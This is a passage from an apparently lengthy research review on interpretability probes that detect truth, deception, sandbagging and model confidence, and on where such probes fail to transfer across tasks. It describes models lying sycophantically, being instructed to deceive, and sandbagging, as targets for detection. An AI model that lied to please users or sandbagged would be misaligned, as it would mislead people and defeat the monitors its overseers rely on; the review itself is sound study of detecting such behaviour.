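Poulis and colleagues tested the effect of depth directly by training a probe at every layer. They used nine sets of true and false statements that needed different numbers of steps to check. Three sets, taken from Marks and Tegmark, were simple factual tasks: a plain fact about a city, a negated fact, and two facts joined by "and". Another three involved counting from lists of two, five or six cities, for example "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille". The last three were sums with one, two or three operations.

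Truth became readable in early layers for the simple factual tasks and in much later ones for sums and longer lists. At layer 12, a probe trained on one-operation sums scored only about 0.65 on held-out sums. A truth probe from that layer would probably fail on sums whatever it had learned, because the model hasn't finished the calculation by that point.

At layer 25, the simplest probes no longer reversed, but a probe trained on plain facts still did much worse on the longer lists than on negated and joined facts. Training on two-city lists did not help. That probe scored 0.57 on five-city lists, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on five-city lists, so it retained only 22% of the signal above the 0.5 chance level. Two-city statements can be checked as two separate facts, and performance dropped as soon as the list had three cities and the model had to count.

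Sums showed the same pattern. Probes trained on sums with one operation did much worse on sums with two, and probes trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three. But the probe for one-operation sums averaged 0.96 on the three simple factual tasks. The number of intermediate steps may matter more than whether a task is about cities or numbers, which fits the trivia probe's success on simple sums and failure on word problems. The harder statements were also longer, so length may be part of the explanation.

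The researchers next put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For the simple factual tasks, the directions found with this prompt were almost at right angles to those found with bare statements. Transfer from sums to simple facts improved to 1.0 for one-operation sums and 0.96 for two-operation sums, which had transferred poorly without the question. Transfer to longer lists stayed poor under every prompt.

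Replacing the question with a nonsense sentence ("Green table running bright.") also changed the directions, but by less, and did not improve transfer in the same way. Keeping the question but removing "Answer:" left the directions close to the original ones, so the question alone wasn't enough to change them much. One possible reason is that "Answer:" marks the point where the model has to give its verdict, and a probe there may partly detect the upcoming "yes" or "no".

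Instructions matter even more for deception probes, because researchers often use instructions to create the labels. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 2 9B the same factual sentences after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be deceptive. They then trained probes to tell which instruction the model had received. Across 2,000 probes, the choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in scores, and the layer only 2.7%. They compared three layers, all in the middle or later part of the model, so the small effect of layer doesn't conflict with the reversals Poulis and colleagues found in early layers.

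The default pair of instructions told the model to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person, and the resulting probe scored 0.374 on one part of MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie. A probe trained with instructions about dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697. Across ten datasets, the average score rose from 0.689 with the default pair to 0.797 with the best pair for each dataset. Natarajan and colleagues picked those best pairs after seeing the scores, which inflates the gain. A single pair chosen on a small validation sample averaged 0.721.

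Probes trained on the test datasets scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations nearly always separated honest from deceptive responses. It was harder to find a single direction that separated them on every dataset. "Deception" may cover too many different things, such as bluffing, concealment and yielding to pressure, for one pair of instructions to represent them all.

### General and specific directions together

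A probe that fails to transfer may still contain a general signal that task-specific directions outweigh. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that this is common. On their account, a model has some directions that track truth in every domain, some that do so in a few, and some that do so in only one. A probe trained on one domain uses whatever mixture of these best separates its training examples, so it can fail elsewhere even when a general direction exists.

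They tested this mainly on Llama 3.3 70B with five types of truth:

- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
- logical (if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C)
- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
- ethical (whether an action is wrong)

They also built a dataset of sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to please the user. They first recorded the model's answers to multiple-choice science and mathematics questions. Then they asked again, adding a biography of a user with relevant expertise and the answer that user preferred. If the user preferred a different answer and the model switched to it, the response counted as a lie. If the user preferred the model's original answer and the model repeated it, the response counted as honest. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe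 can't tell lies from honest responses by detecting agreement.

In another dataset, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. The user therefore expected false statements, so Ying and colleagues counted true statements as lies.

Probes scored above 0.95 on held-out data in every domain. Those trained on any of the five types of truth transferred well to the other four, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-reversed lies. A probe trained on expectation-reversed lies scored about 0.28 on the ordinary types of truth.

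A perfect detector of literal truth should score close to 0 on expectation-reversed lies, because the labels are the opposite of literal truth. A score near 0.5 is therefore a failure whether the probe is meant to match the labels or literal truth, but a score near 0 would have been good evidence for a stable truth signal. On the sycophantic answers, the probes may have failed partly because of the format, since a reply such as "I believe the best answer is (D)" looks nothing like the training statements. Testing the probes on the same questions without the user's opinion would show how much of the failure comes from the format.

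Format probably doesn't explain the whole failure, because the probes did better in base models, the versions that exist before developers train them to act as assistants. Probes trained on the fictional, logical, empirical and definitional statements scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of both Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Ying and colleagues suggest that assistant training separates sycophantic lying from other falsehoods inside the model, which might help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. This is speculative, since the training could have caused the separation and the sycophancy independently. In two Qwen models, the difference appeared only when the researchers trained the probes with tighter constraints.

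Ying and colleagues then trained one probe on all the domains together, and it did about as well on each domain as the best single-domain probe. They conclude that a general direction exists and that the single-domain probes had missed it.

Yoo and Skapars offer more direct evidence that probes mix useful and misleading directions. They kept the first 100 principal components of the role-play activations, which are the perpendicular directions along which the examples vary most. A probe trained on sandbagging with these components scored 0.869, so the components contained the information needed to detect sandbagging. They then searched for a small subset of components that would let a probe trained only on role-play rank sandbagging responses correctly.

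About 14 components were enough to raise the score from 0.606 to 0.832 and the share of signal retained from 29% to 90%. Keeping the components that the role-play probe weighted most heavily gave no such improvement, so the probe had evidently relied on the wrong ones.

However, the search used labelled sandbagging examples to choose the components, which is a form of training. Yoo and Skapars also tried a method that needed no target labels. They had a language model describe each component from the role-play examples that scored highest and lowest on it, then rate how likely it was to generalise. A probe using the 19 top-rated components scored only 0.662 on sandbagging. The method did much better on reports about insider trading, where it raised the score from 0.706 to 0.881.

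### Comparing, erasing and steering directions

Earlier studies often took a low cosine between two probes' directions as a sign that they had found different signals. Ying and colleagues argue that the ordinary cosine is misleading because it gives equal weight to every dimension of the activation space. Most of their data varied along fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions, and differences between two probes in the remaining dimensions have almost no effect on the scores. They therefore weight the cosine by the covariance of the test data:

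cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B)

Here w_A and w_B are the two directions, and Σ is a table of how much each dimension varies and how the dimensions vary together. Suppose activations have two dimensions that vary independently, with variances of 100 and 1. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, so their ordinary cosine is 0. Their weighted cosine is (100 − 1)/(100 + 1), or about 0.98, because they differ only in the second dimension, where the activations vary little.

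Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variance in transfer scores, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. For instance, the definitional and empirical directions had an ordinary cosine near zero even though the transfer AUROC was 0.99. On five kinds of simulated data, the weighted cosine explained at least 95.7% of the variance and the ordinary cosine at most 55.3%.

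This is a good reason not to infer, as Azizian and colleagues did, that nearly orthogonal directions represent separate signals. It is a weaker explanation of why transfer fails. The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If probe B ranks its own task almost perfectly, any probe whose scores correlate strongly with B's will also rank that task well, so a close relationship between the weighted cosine and AUROC is nearly guaranteed. The measure also requires a probe trained on the new task, so it can't predict failure on a task without labels.

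To show that general and specific directions coexist, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all the domains, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated the process on what was left. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on insider-trading examples. After removing a series of these shared directions, they trained new probes on single domains. Most of these probes were still accurate on their own domain but close to chance on the others.

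In a second experiment, they erased all the linear information about one type of truth and retrained the probes. Probes for the other types still separated their own examples perfectly, but they now transferred to some domains and failed on others. Successful transfer between two domains therefore doesn't mean that the domains share only one direction, or that either depends on that direction.

Some of these directions may still be surface cues, because Ying and colleagues counted any direction that predicted the labels as a truth direction. They used a language model to turn true statements into false ones, sometimes by adding "not", and used the same methods for four of the five types, so negation could have helped a probe transfer among those four. But negation is unlikely to account for all of the transfer, because they also made other changes, such as replacing Paris with Berlin, and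 the ethical examples had a different form.

Steering gave the general direction less support. The researchers added directions to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B while it processed 1,024 factual questions, each paired with a right answer and a wrong one. They measured the change in log P(right) − log P(wrong), where P is the model's probability for an answer. Domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which increases the ratio of P(right) to P(wrong) by about 5%. The general direction lowered the difference by 0.07.

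These effects are small, and directions learned from facts have an advantage on factual questions. The sycophancy-specific direction did even more harm than the general one. Still, if the model used a single truth signal everywhere, we would expect the general direction to help with facts. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may only be a combination of domain-specific directions, which would make it useful for detecting falsehoods but not for changing the model's behaviour.

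### Does joint training reach an unseen task?

A jointly trained probe can succeed by combining a separate signal from each task, which makes its success much weaker evidence of a shared signal. Suppose truth changes only the first number of an activation in task A and only the second in task B. The direction (1, 0) is perfect on A and at chance on B, while (0, 1) does the opposite. The direction (1, 1) is perfect on both, although the tasks share no signal. Separate signals would therefore produce poor transfer between single tasks followed by success in joint training.

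A third task can distinguish the two possibilities. If truth in task C changes only the third number, a probe that combines the signals for A and B will perform at chance on C, whereas a probe that has found a shared signal should still work. The joint probe therefore has to be tested on a domain outside its training data.

Ying and colleagues did not test their all-domain probe on a domain left out of training. They used five-fold cross-validation, which holds out a fifth of the examples at a time, but the training data still included other examples from every domain. Their closest result comes from training a probe on four types of truth and testing it on sycophantic lying, which gave AUROCs of 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat models. They accept that detecting sycophantic lies reliably requires training on them. It remains unclear whether the all-domain probe found a shared signal or combined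 separate signals from different domains.

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested probes on whole datasets left out of training. The probes predicted whether an answer supplied to the model was correct. Some were trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, while others were trained on three datasets and tested on a fourth. The table shows average AUROCs on science questions, common-sense questions and factual claims.

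| Model | Trained on TruthfulQA | Trained on three other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| GPT-2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

For the five newer models, this is much better evidence of a shared signal than success on familiar domains. Mistral-7B went from below chance to 0.81 without any examples from the test dataset, so its earlier failure did not mean it lacked a general signal.

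However, the averages leave out HaluEval, the dataset on which transfer was worst. Probes trained on TruthfulQA scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on HaluEval, while probes trained on HaluEval reached 0.99 on held-out examples. Cho and colleagues excluded the dataset because its examples have a very different structure. That may be why transfer failed, but a claim about general transfer ought to include such cases. The 0.99 score could also come from a surface cue, in which case HaluEval would be a poor test of any truth signal.

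Asking the model directly is also a strong alternative to the joint probe. When Cho and colleagues asked Qwen2-7B whether each answer was true and used the probability it gave to "True", the AUROC was 0.93–0.95 on the same three kinds of question. The probe's success is evidence that they share a signal, but it doesn't show that the activations contain anything the output lacks.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained probes for Llama 2 7B on 41 datasets covering 14 kinds of task, then tested them on eight datasets from three other kinds. The probes classified about 70% of the test examples correctly, compared with at most about 54% for probes trained only on TruthfulQA and 50% for guessing. Training on ten examples from each dataset worked nearly as well as training on 800, so the improvement came mainly from the variety of the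 training data.

Training a probe on many datasets weakens only the cues that differ between them. For several datasets, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 write the false answers, so a probe might have learned to recognise GPT-4's style. On three sentence-completion datasets that came with their own wrong answers, one kind of probe was right 62–71% of the time, so a modest signal seems to remain without that cue.

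### Concluding that there is no general signal

A claim that a model has no general signal rests on failed searches for one, so its strength depends on how thorough those searches were. Azizian and colleagues searched weighted combinations of six tasks' directions without success. This was a strong attempt, because even a direction that merely combined the six signals would have passed if those signals had covered the new task. However, the search was linear and used only the directions that the six probes had already found.

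A linear probe can miss a signal that a more flexible probe finds. Bhandari and colleagues trained probes on trivia for Gemma 2 2B, then tested them on questions about obscure subjects. A small neural network scored 0.65, while the best linear probe scored 0.56 and the other two linear probes were not clearly better than chance. A more flexible probe doesn't reliably help, though. On the same questions in a Qwen model, the simplest linear probe scored 0.67 and the network scored 0.57.

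The part of a signal that transfers may also be easy to overlook during training. Bhandari and colleagues compressed Gemma's activations from 2,304 dimensions to the 16 that captured most of the variation in the trivia data. The probe kept 72% of its margin above chance on trivia, but its score on the obscure questions was no longer clearly above chance. It needed about 256 dimensions to recover fully. Simplifying the probe based on trivia alone would have discarded most of the dimensions it needed for the obscure questions.

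The GPT-2 models in the experiment by Cho and colleagues come closest to a case where a signal common to the tasks may be missing. Probes trained and tested on TruthfulQA scored 0.73–0.75, so the models had some usable signal there, but training probes on three datasets barely helped with a fourth. The GPT-2 models are small and old and had no instruction training, while every newer model in the comparison did, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of size from that of instruction training. Training probes on a wider range of tasks might still reveal a weak common signal.

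## When a learned confidence signal transfers, what has it learned?

A confidence signal that works on a new task must track something the old and new tasks have in common, but its success doesn't show what that is. If two quantities rise and fall together on most questions, a signal that tracks one will also predict the other, so it will appear to transfer as a measure of either. The two main candidates are accuracy, the chance that the model is right, and output consistency, how concentrated its answers are on a single option, whether or not that option is right.

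Suppose a model consistently answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly and consistently gives the same wrong answer to another 10. On the remaining 30, its answer varies and is right half the time. A signal that tracks only consistency gives the first 70 questions one high score and the other 30 one low score. Counting ties as half, its AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones is 0.70, even though it doesn't distinguish consistently right answers from consistently wrong ones. Its AUROC would also be about 0.70 on any new task with a similar mix of these three kinds of question.

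With 40 reliably right and 30 reliably wrong questions, the same signal would score only 0.53. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports a similar problem in AI agents, models that carry out tasks in several steps. Agents were right on 82–87% of tasks when they took much the same steps on every attempt, and on 41–65% when their steps varied widely. But on hard tasks, the automatic marking counted 52 of 61 consistent cases as wrong, and about 70% of those were genuine confident errors. Questions that a model reliably gets wrong are therefore the best test of which quantity a signal follows.

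### Training a model to predict its own success

Much of the work on trained confidence builds on a method from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). The researchers, at Anthropic, had a model write 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, they put the question in the training data 20 times labelled "I know" and 10 times labelled "I don't know". They then fine-tuned the model (trained it further) so that an extra output, called P(IK), predicted the probability that "I know" the answer from the question alone.

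The table gives AUROCs for their largest model, which had 52 billion parameters.

| Tested on | Trained on trivia | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, stories and code |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Story completion | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Python code | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Word problems (GSM8K) | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Only the word problems were new to both versions, so the rise from 0.62 to 0.75 is the best evidence that varied training helped on an unfamiliar task. Calibration transferred less well. The version trained on trivia mostly underestimated its chances on new tasks, and on story completion it gave low scores to nearly everything.

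Kadavath and colleagues recognised that P(IK) might measure how hard a question is for any model. To test this, they compared two models of the same size, A and B, trained on different text, using trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions that only A got right and 0.408 on those that only B got right. Model B's averages on the same two sets were 0.409 and 0.477. Part of the signal was therefore specific to the model, but the differences were small.

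P(IK) also responded to new information. For an obscure question about a state's rodeo hall of fame, it rose from 18% to 78% when the researchers added the relevant Wikipedia article. A fixed impression of the question's difficulty can't explain that rise, but output consistency can, because the article would also make the model settle on one answer.

A model can be highly accurate without being consistent. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of asking a model to name a composite number (one that is not prime) up to 100. A model that picked numbers at random would be right about three-quarters of the time, even though its answers would vary widely. Multiple-choice questions with one right option exclude such cases, so accuracy and consistency differ most on the questions the model reliably gets wrong.

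### Accuracy against output consistency

Yax and colleagues adapted the method to multiple-choice questions, where they could calculate both quantities exactly. Accuracy on a question is the probability p that the model gives to the right option. Output consistency is 1 − H/log M, the rescaled entropy introduced earlier.

Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to a four-option question 95% of the time and the right answer 3% of the time. The table compares this question with two others.

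| Question | Probability of right option | Probabilities of other options | Accuracy | Output consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliably right | 0.95 | 0.03, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Pure guess | 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Reliably wrong | 0.03 | 0.95, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.82 |

A signal that tracked accuracy would be lower for the question the model reliably gets wrong than for the one it guesses on, whereas a signal that tracked consistency would be the same for the questions it reliably gets wrong and reliably gets right.

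Training on accuracy doesn't guarantee the first result. Suppose the network can detect only consistency, and that four-fifths of the questions with a consistency of 0.82 are reliably right and the rest are reliably wrong. The prediction that minimises average squared error on these questions is then 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.03, or about 0.77. The network would predict 77% for the reliably wrong question and 25% for the pure guess, so it could be well calibrated on average and still fail on the errors that matter most.

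Yax and colleagues trained ten small open models on questions about academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic. The academic and arithmetic questions each came in four-option and ten-option versions, making five datasets. For each dataset, they trained a linear probe on the model's last layer, together with small changes to the model's weights, to predict accuracy before the model answered. They left computer science, history and philosophy out of the academic training questions, and ophthalmology, physiology and skin out of the medical ones. The arithmetic test was multiplication by a single digit.

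The average correlation between the models' confidence and their accuracy on the test topics rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 after, and it improved for every model and dataset. However, the first figure uses percentages the models stated and the second uses a probe's readings, so training may not account for the whole difference. A probe on the original models would have been a fairer baseline, since such probes can often predict errors without any change to the model. The training also left the adjusted networks unable to answer questions, so each became, in effect, a predictor of the original model's behaviour.

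The trained confidence followed different quantities on different datasets. For Qwen3.5-9B on the medical questions, it correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The confidence was high for many questions that the model almost always got wrong, and it never fell below 25%, the chance of guessing correctly. A network relying on consistency would behave this way. On the arithmetic questions, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

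Across the ten models, the correlation with accuracy was 0.12 lower than the correlation with consistency on the academic and medical questions, and 0.27 higher on arithmetic. Yax and colleagues suspected that the difference depended on how close the test topics were to the training topics. Single-digit multiplication falls between types of arithmetic problem the models had trained on, whereas ophthalmology is a separate subject. So they tested every trained model on all five datasets. Models trained on arithmetic followed consistency when tested on academic and medical questions, and models trained on those questions followed consistency on all five datasets, including arithmetic.

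The pattern also held for individual questions. The further a question was in meaning from the training data, the more its predicted confidence tended to match consistency rather than accuracy (r = 0.49), though distance explains only about a quarter of the variation. During training, the models' predicted confidence matched consistency first. On the academic and medical datasets, it later matched accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but this did not carry over to the test topics.

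Yax and colleagues compare the consistency signal to first-person knowledge, because the model has access to how concentrated its answers are on any question. They compare the accuracy signal to third-person knowledge, because an observer could learn from the same record which kinds of question the model gets right. In the terms of the animal experiments, that record is a public cue. So the consistency signal, which transfers best, looks more like a state of the model, even though it is less closely tied to the truth.

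Another possible explanation for the arithmetic result, which the experiment doesn't rule out, is that the adjusted network got better at arithmetic. If it could work out the right option, it could recognise sums the original model would get wrong, without having learned anything about that model's typical performance.

The consistency signal could also have appeared only because the probe read the last layer, which prepares the answer. Yax and colleagues repeated the training with a probe halfway through each network. Confidence still followed consistency about as closely on the academic and medical questions, so the signal does not depend on reading the finished answer. On arithmetic, the advantage of accuracy nearly disappeared, which suggests that the accuracy signal depends on later layers.

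Calling the consistency signal a failure of self-knowledge would be harsh, because a model has no direct access to the facts and may have learned a false belief as firmly as a true one. Yax and colleagues point to a 2021 study by Caziot and Mamassian in which people's confidence in perceptual judgements also followed consistency more closely than accuracy.

A signal that has a correlation of 0.94 with consistency may still contain further information about accuracy. To find out, researchers have to compare the signal on right and wrong answers that are equally consistent.

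### Comparing equally confident answers

Wang (2026) made this comparison in *Confidently Wrong*, using questions about companies' financial reports. Three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters answered about 6,100 questions from FinQA, which require calculations such as the growth of a figure between two years. Wang had the models answer each question eight more times and called the original answer confident if all eight new answers agreed with it. Confident wrong answers made up 19% of all answers from Qwen3-8B, 14% from Gemma-2-9B and 5% from Llama-3.1-8B.

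Wang trained linear probes on all the answers but evaluated them only on the confident group. The table gives the probes' AUROCs alongside that of the best single output signal. The output signals were token probabilities and the model's judgement of whether its answer was true.

| Model | Probe, all answers | Probe, confident answers | Best output signal, confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
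| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.62 |

A probe that measured only consistency should have scored close to 0.5 within this group. It might have scored somewhat above 0.5, because unanimous answers are not all equally consistent. A model that gives an answer 95% of the time will repeat it eight times in a row about 66% of the time, and one that gives it 80% of the time will do so about 17% of the time. The probes' scores fell only slightly, so the probes must have used other information as well.

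Some of that information came from the text. Wang trained the same kind of probe on a network with random weights, and the probe still scored about 0.63 on a smaller sample of all answers. The probe for Llama did not score far above that. Probes applied before the model began to answer scored 0.70–0.73 on confident answers, so they may have identified kinds of question that the model tends to get wrong.

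The probes also transferred badly. When Wang trained them on one of two financial question sets, FinQA and TAT-QA, and tested them on the other, the AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.16, and the probes usually did worse than the output signals. This fits Yax and colleagues' finding that information about accuracy beyond consistency was mostly specific to the training task.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) called an error self-consistent if the model gave an equivalent answer in all of 15 further samples. In larger models, other errors were much rarer but self-consistent ones were not. They then trained small neural-network probes for four models on either science or trivia questions, and tested separately how well the probes distinguished right answers from self-consistent errors and from other errors.

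On self-consistent errors, the average AUROC was 0.81 when training and test questions came from the same dataset and 0.75 when they came from different ones. On other errors, the averages were 0.91 and 0.89. The transferred signal was weaker on self-consistent errors, where consistency could not help, but it was still well above chance. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies between samples, scored only 0.36–0.54 on these errors.

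These results count against the idea that models can't detect such errors at all from their own activations. The two datasets were fairly similar, though, and probes can still use cues in the questions. Tan and colleagues also found that probes on a second, larger model detected the first model's self-consistent errors better than probes on the first model did. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. A probe can therefore succeed by using factual knowledge that the first model lacks. That knowledge is useful for catching errors, but it is not a state of the first model.

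### Training one kind of report or several

A transfer test can also vary how the model is asked to report its confidence. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B on two kinds of report. The model either answered a question and stated its confidence as a number, or saw two questions and chose the one it was more likely to answer correctly.

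The researchers based the targets for both stated confidence and comparisons on how consistent the model's answers were. They sampled ten answers to each question and calculated the share that matched the most common one. For stated confidence, they replaced this share with the model's actual accuracy at that level of consistency, plus a little random noise. If answers with a share of 8 out of 10 were right only 35% of the time, the target would be about 0.35. For comparisons, the correct choice was the question with the more consistent answers.

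A question the model consistently answered wrong therefore had the same target, apart from noise, as one from the same dataset that it consistently answered right. When Steyvers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-mini on the raw shares instead, its confidence was much less well calibrated but ranked right answers above wrong ones about as well as it did with the corrected targets. The correction for actual accuracy changed the confidence levels the model stated but taught it little about which of its consistent answers were wrong.

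Training on academic questions, word problems and trivia carried over to three new sets of questions, about common misconceptions, medicine and law. The table shows GPT-4.1-mini's average AUROCs on these sets, with stated confidence scored against correctness and comparisons scored against consistency.

| Trained on | Stated confidence | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Stated confidence | 0.70 | 0.58 |
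| Comparison | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Both | 0.74 | 0.73 |

Each kind of training helped with its own kind of report on new subjects, but neither helped with the other, so the learned skill is narrow. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the model learned two separate routines instead of two ways to express one signal. The model might instead have a single signal and need separate practice in using it for each kind of report. This result doesn't show which explanation is right.

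Training on both tasks produced the best results in both columns, which suggests that training on one can help with the other. But the model had practised both kinds of report, so the result doesn't show whether the signal transfers to a new kind. A stronger test would check whether the same model, without being trained to decline questions, could decline those it was likely to get wrong. The benefit also varied between models. For Llama, joint training improved stated confidence, but the comparison score was 0.66, down from 0.69 with training on comparisons alone.

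Steyvers and colleagues also say that the trained model was better at picking the more consistent question than the one it answered correctly. For GPT-4.1-mini, this is true of the improvement from training on the original subjects, but not of the final scores, which both averaged 0.70 across the six test sets after comparison training on all three datasets. The evidence that this model followed consistency rather than accuracy is therefore weaker than in the experiments by Yax and colleagues.

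In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) mainly wanted each sentence's stated confidence to match how consistently the model would repeat its content in new samples. They trained models by reinforcement learning, which makes the responses that earn the highest rewards more likely. The reward also included terms for correctness and for calibration against the facts.

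Their method adds a second judgement, in which the model predicts what share of its stated confidences will match. If F is this prediction and G is the actual share, the quality of the judgement is

Z = 1 − (F − G)²

A model that predicts 0.9 when the actual share is 0.5 gets a Z of 0.84. When a response is more faithful than the average for that question, the method multiplies the faithfulness part of its advantage by 1 + Z, so the response counts for more when the model's prediction is more accurate.

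Liu and colleagues used 2,000 questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions, and tested the models on ten datasets that included mathematics and science. On a measure of faithfulness from 0 to 1, the average rose from 0.60 to 0.84 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.54 to 0.83 for Qwen3-8B. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached 0.77 and 0.51. Using any of three other datasets for training gave averages of 0.80 or 0.81. (An earlier round of training had taught the models the answer format and prepared them to use it across tasks, so PopQA was not their only preparation.)

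This is unusually broad transfer, and it makes sense if a model can read its own consistency on any question. But a model scores well on faithfulness even when it states 95% confidence in a wrong answer, provided it gives that answer 95% of the time. For Llama, the new method was more faithful than ordinary reinforcement learning but had a worse Brier score, 0.26 against 0.20. The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and correctness, so lower is better. Testing how well a model expresses its consistency therefore can't replace testing how well it predicts its errors.

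### Confidence and commitment

Untrained verbal confidence may track a third quantity, the model's readiness to stand by its answer. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked four models multiple-choice questions and had them rate their confidence. The models later saw their answers again and chose whether to give each one to a user or reply "I don't know". They gave their ratings before being told about this second step.

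The ratings predicted the later decision better than they predicted whether the answer was right, with a median AUROC gap of 0.13 across two datasets and four models. The median gap was only 0.02 for the probability the model gave to its answer.

A model's confidence ratings can predict whether it answers or declines better than they predict correctness, even if they measure only the evidence for an answer. If a model declines whenever its rating falls below a fixed level, the rating will predict the decision almost perfectly, but luck and false beliefs will limit how well it predicts correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of each rating that the answer probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted the decision but was close to chance at predicting correctness.

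On multiple-choice questions, the probability of the chosen answer roughly measures output consistency. Kumaran's result therefore suggests that untrained confidence ratings contain something besides consistency, whereas trained confidence closely followed consistency in the experiments by Yax and colleagues. A finding about what trained confidence measures may not apply to the confidence the same model would state without training.

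## Does the model use the same signal in different tasks?

A signal that transfers across tasks may still have no effect on what the model does. *Abstention Geometry*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a linear probe at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B that distinguished answerable questions from unanswerable ones with 97.4% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two kinds). Yet the model declined only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions. The model may not use this information, or it may use it but decline only when the evidence is very strong. To find out, researchers have to change the signal and observe the behaviour, and separate the signal from the threshold the model applies to it.

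### Why a model can ignore what a probe reads

Each later layer multiplies the activation by its own weights, so it responds to some directions and not to others. Those weights come from training the model to produce good text, while the probe's weights come from a researcher's labels, so the probe can use a direction that later layers barely respond to. This is probably true of most of the error components Patel and colleagues found, which had almost no effect when switched off.

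A model's ability to report on its activations seems similarly limited. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, models learned from labelled examples in the prompt to report where their activations lay along a given direction. Their success depended on the direction, and the directions they could monitor made up only a small part of the activation space.

### Steering and ablation

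Steering adds a vector v to the activation h while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. If adding a confidence direction makes the model decline less, the direction is sufficient to change that behaviour. Ablation removes the variation along a direction instead. With u as the direction scaled to length one and m as the average value of h·u, the new activation is

h′ = h − (h·u)u + mu

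Every question now has the same value along u. If the model's decisions no longer follow its uncertainty, the direction was necessary for them.

A signal can be sufficient without being necessary. Suppose a model holds two copies of its confidence, a and b, and declines when a + b is below 1. Both copies are 0.2 for a doubtful question and 0.9 for an easy one, so it declines the doubtful question and answers the easy one. Adding 0.8 to a raises the doubtful question's total to 1.2, and the model answers it. But if researchers set a to its average of 0.55 on both questions, the totals are 0.75 and 1.45 and neither decision changes, because b still carries the information. (Setting a to zero would make the model decline both questions, which looks like a large effect but comes mostly from using an unusually low value.)

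| Steering changes behaviour? | Ablation changes behaviour? | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model uses the direction and has no adequate substitute |
| Yes | No | The direction can influence behaviour, but the model has other routes or doesn't normally use this one |
| No | Yes | The behaviour depends on the direction, but a uniform push along it is not enough |
| No | No | The direction holds unused information, or the intervention was too weak |

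Steering adds the same vector on every question, so it mainly tests whether the direction can change how often the model declines. Ablation tests whether the direction helps determine which questions the model declines. To show that the model uses the same signal in different tasks, researchers also have to take the direction from one task and steer with it or ablate it in another.

### Controls

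A large enough push in any direction will disrupt a network, and a disrupted model may well decline more questions. Researchers therefore repeat the experiment with random directions of the same size. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to everything the model uses, so this control is rather easy to pass. A direction with another known meaning, such as one that separates history questions from science questions, is a harder test.

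Patel and colleagues used a fairly strict version of this test. In Llama 3.1 8B, they switched off 55 components that were more active both when the model was uncertain and when it was wrong. The average entropy of its answers fell from 0.824 to 0.205, and accuracy rose from 61.9% to 63.0%. Switching off random components, matched for layer and put through the same screening, left entropy at 0.818 and accuracy at 62.0%. They had chosen the 55 components using one set of academic questions, and the effects carried over to two other multiple-choice sets without reselecting the components.

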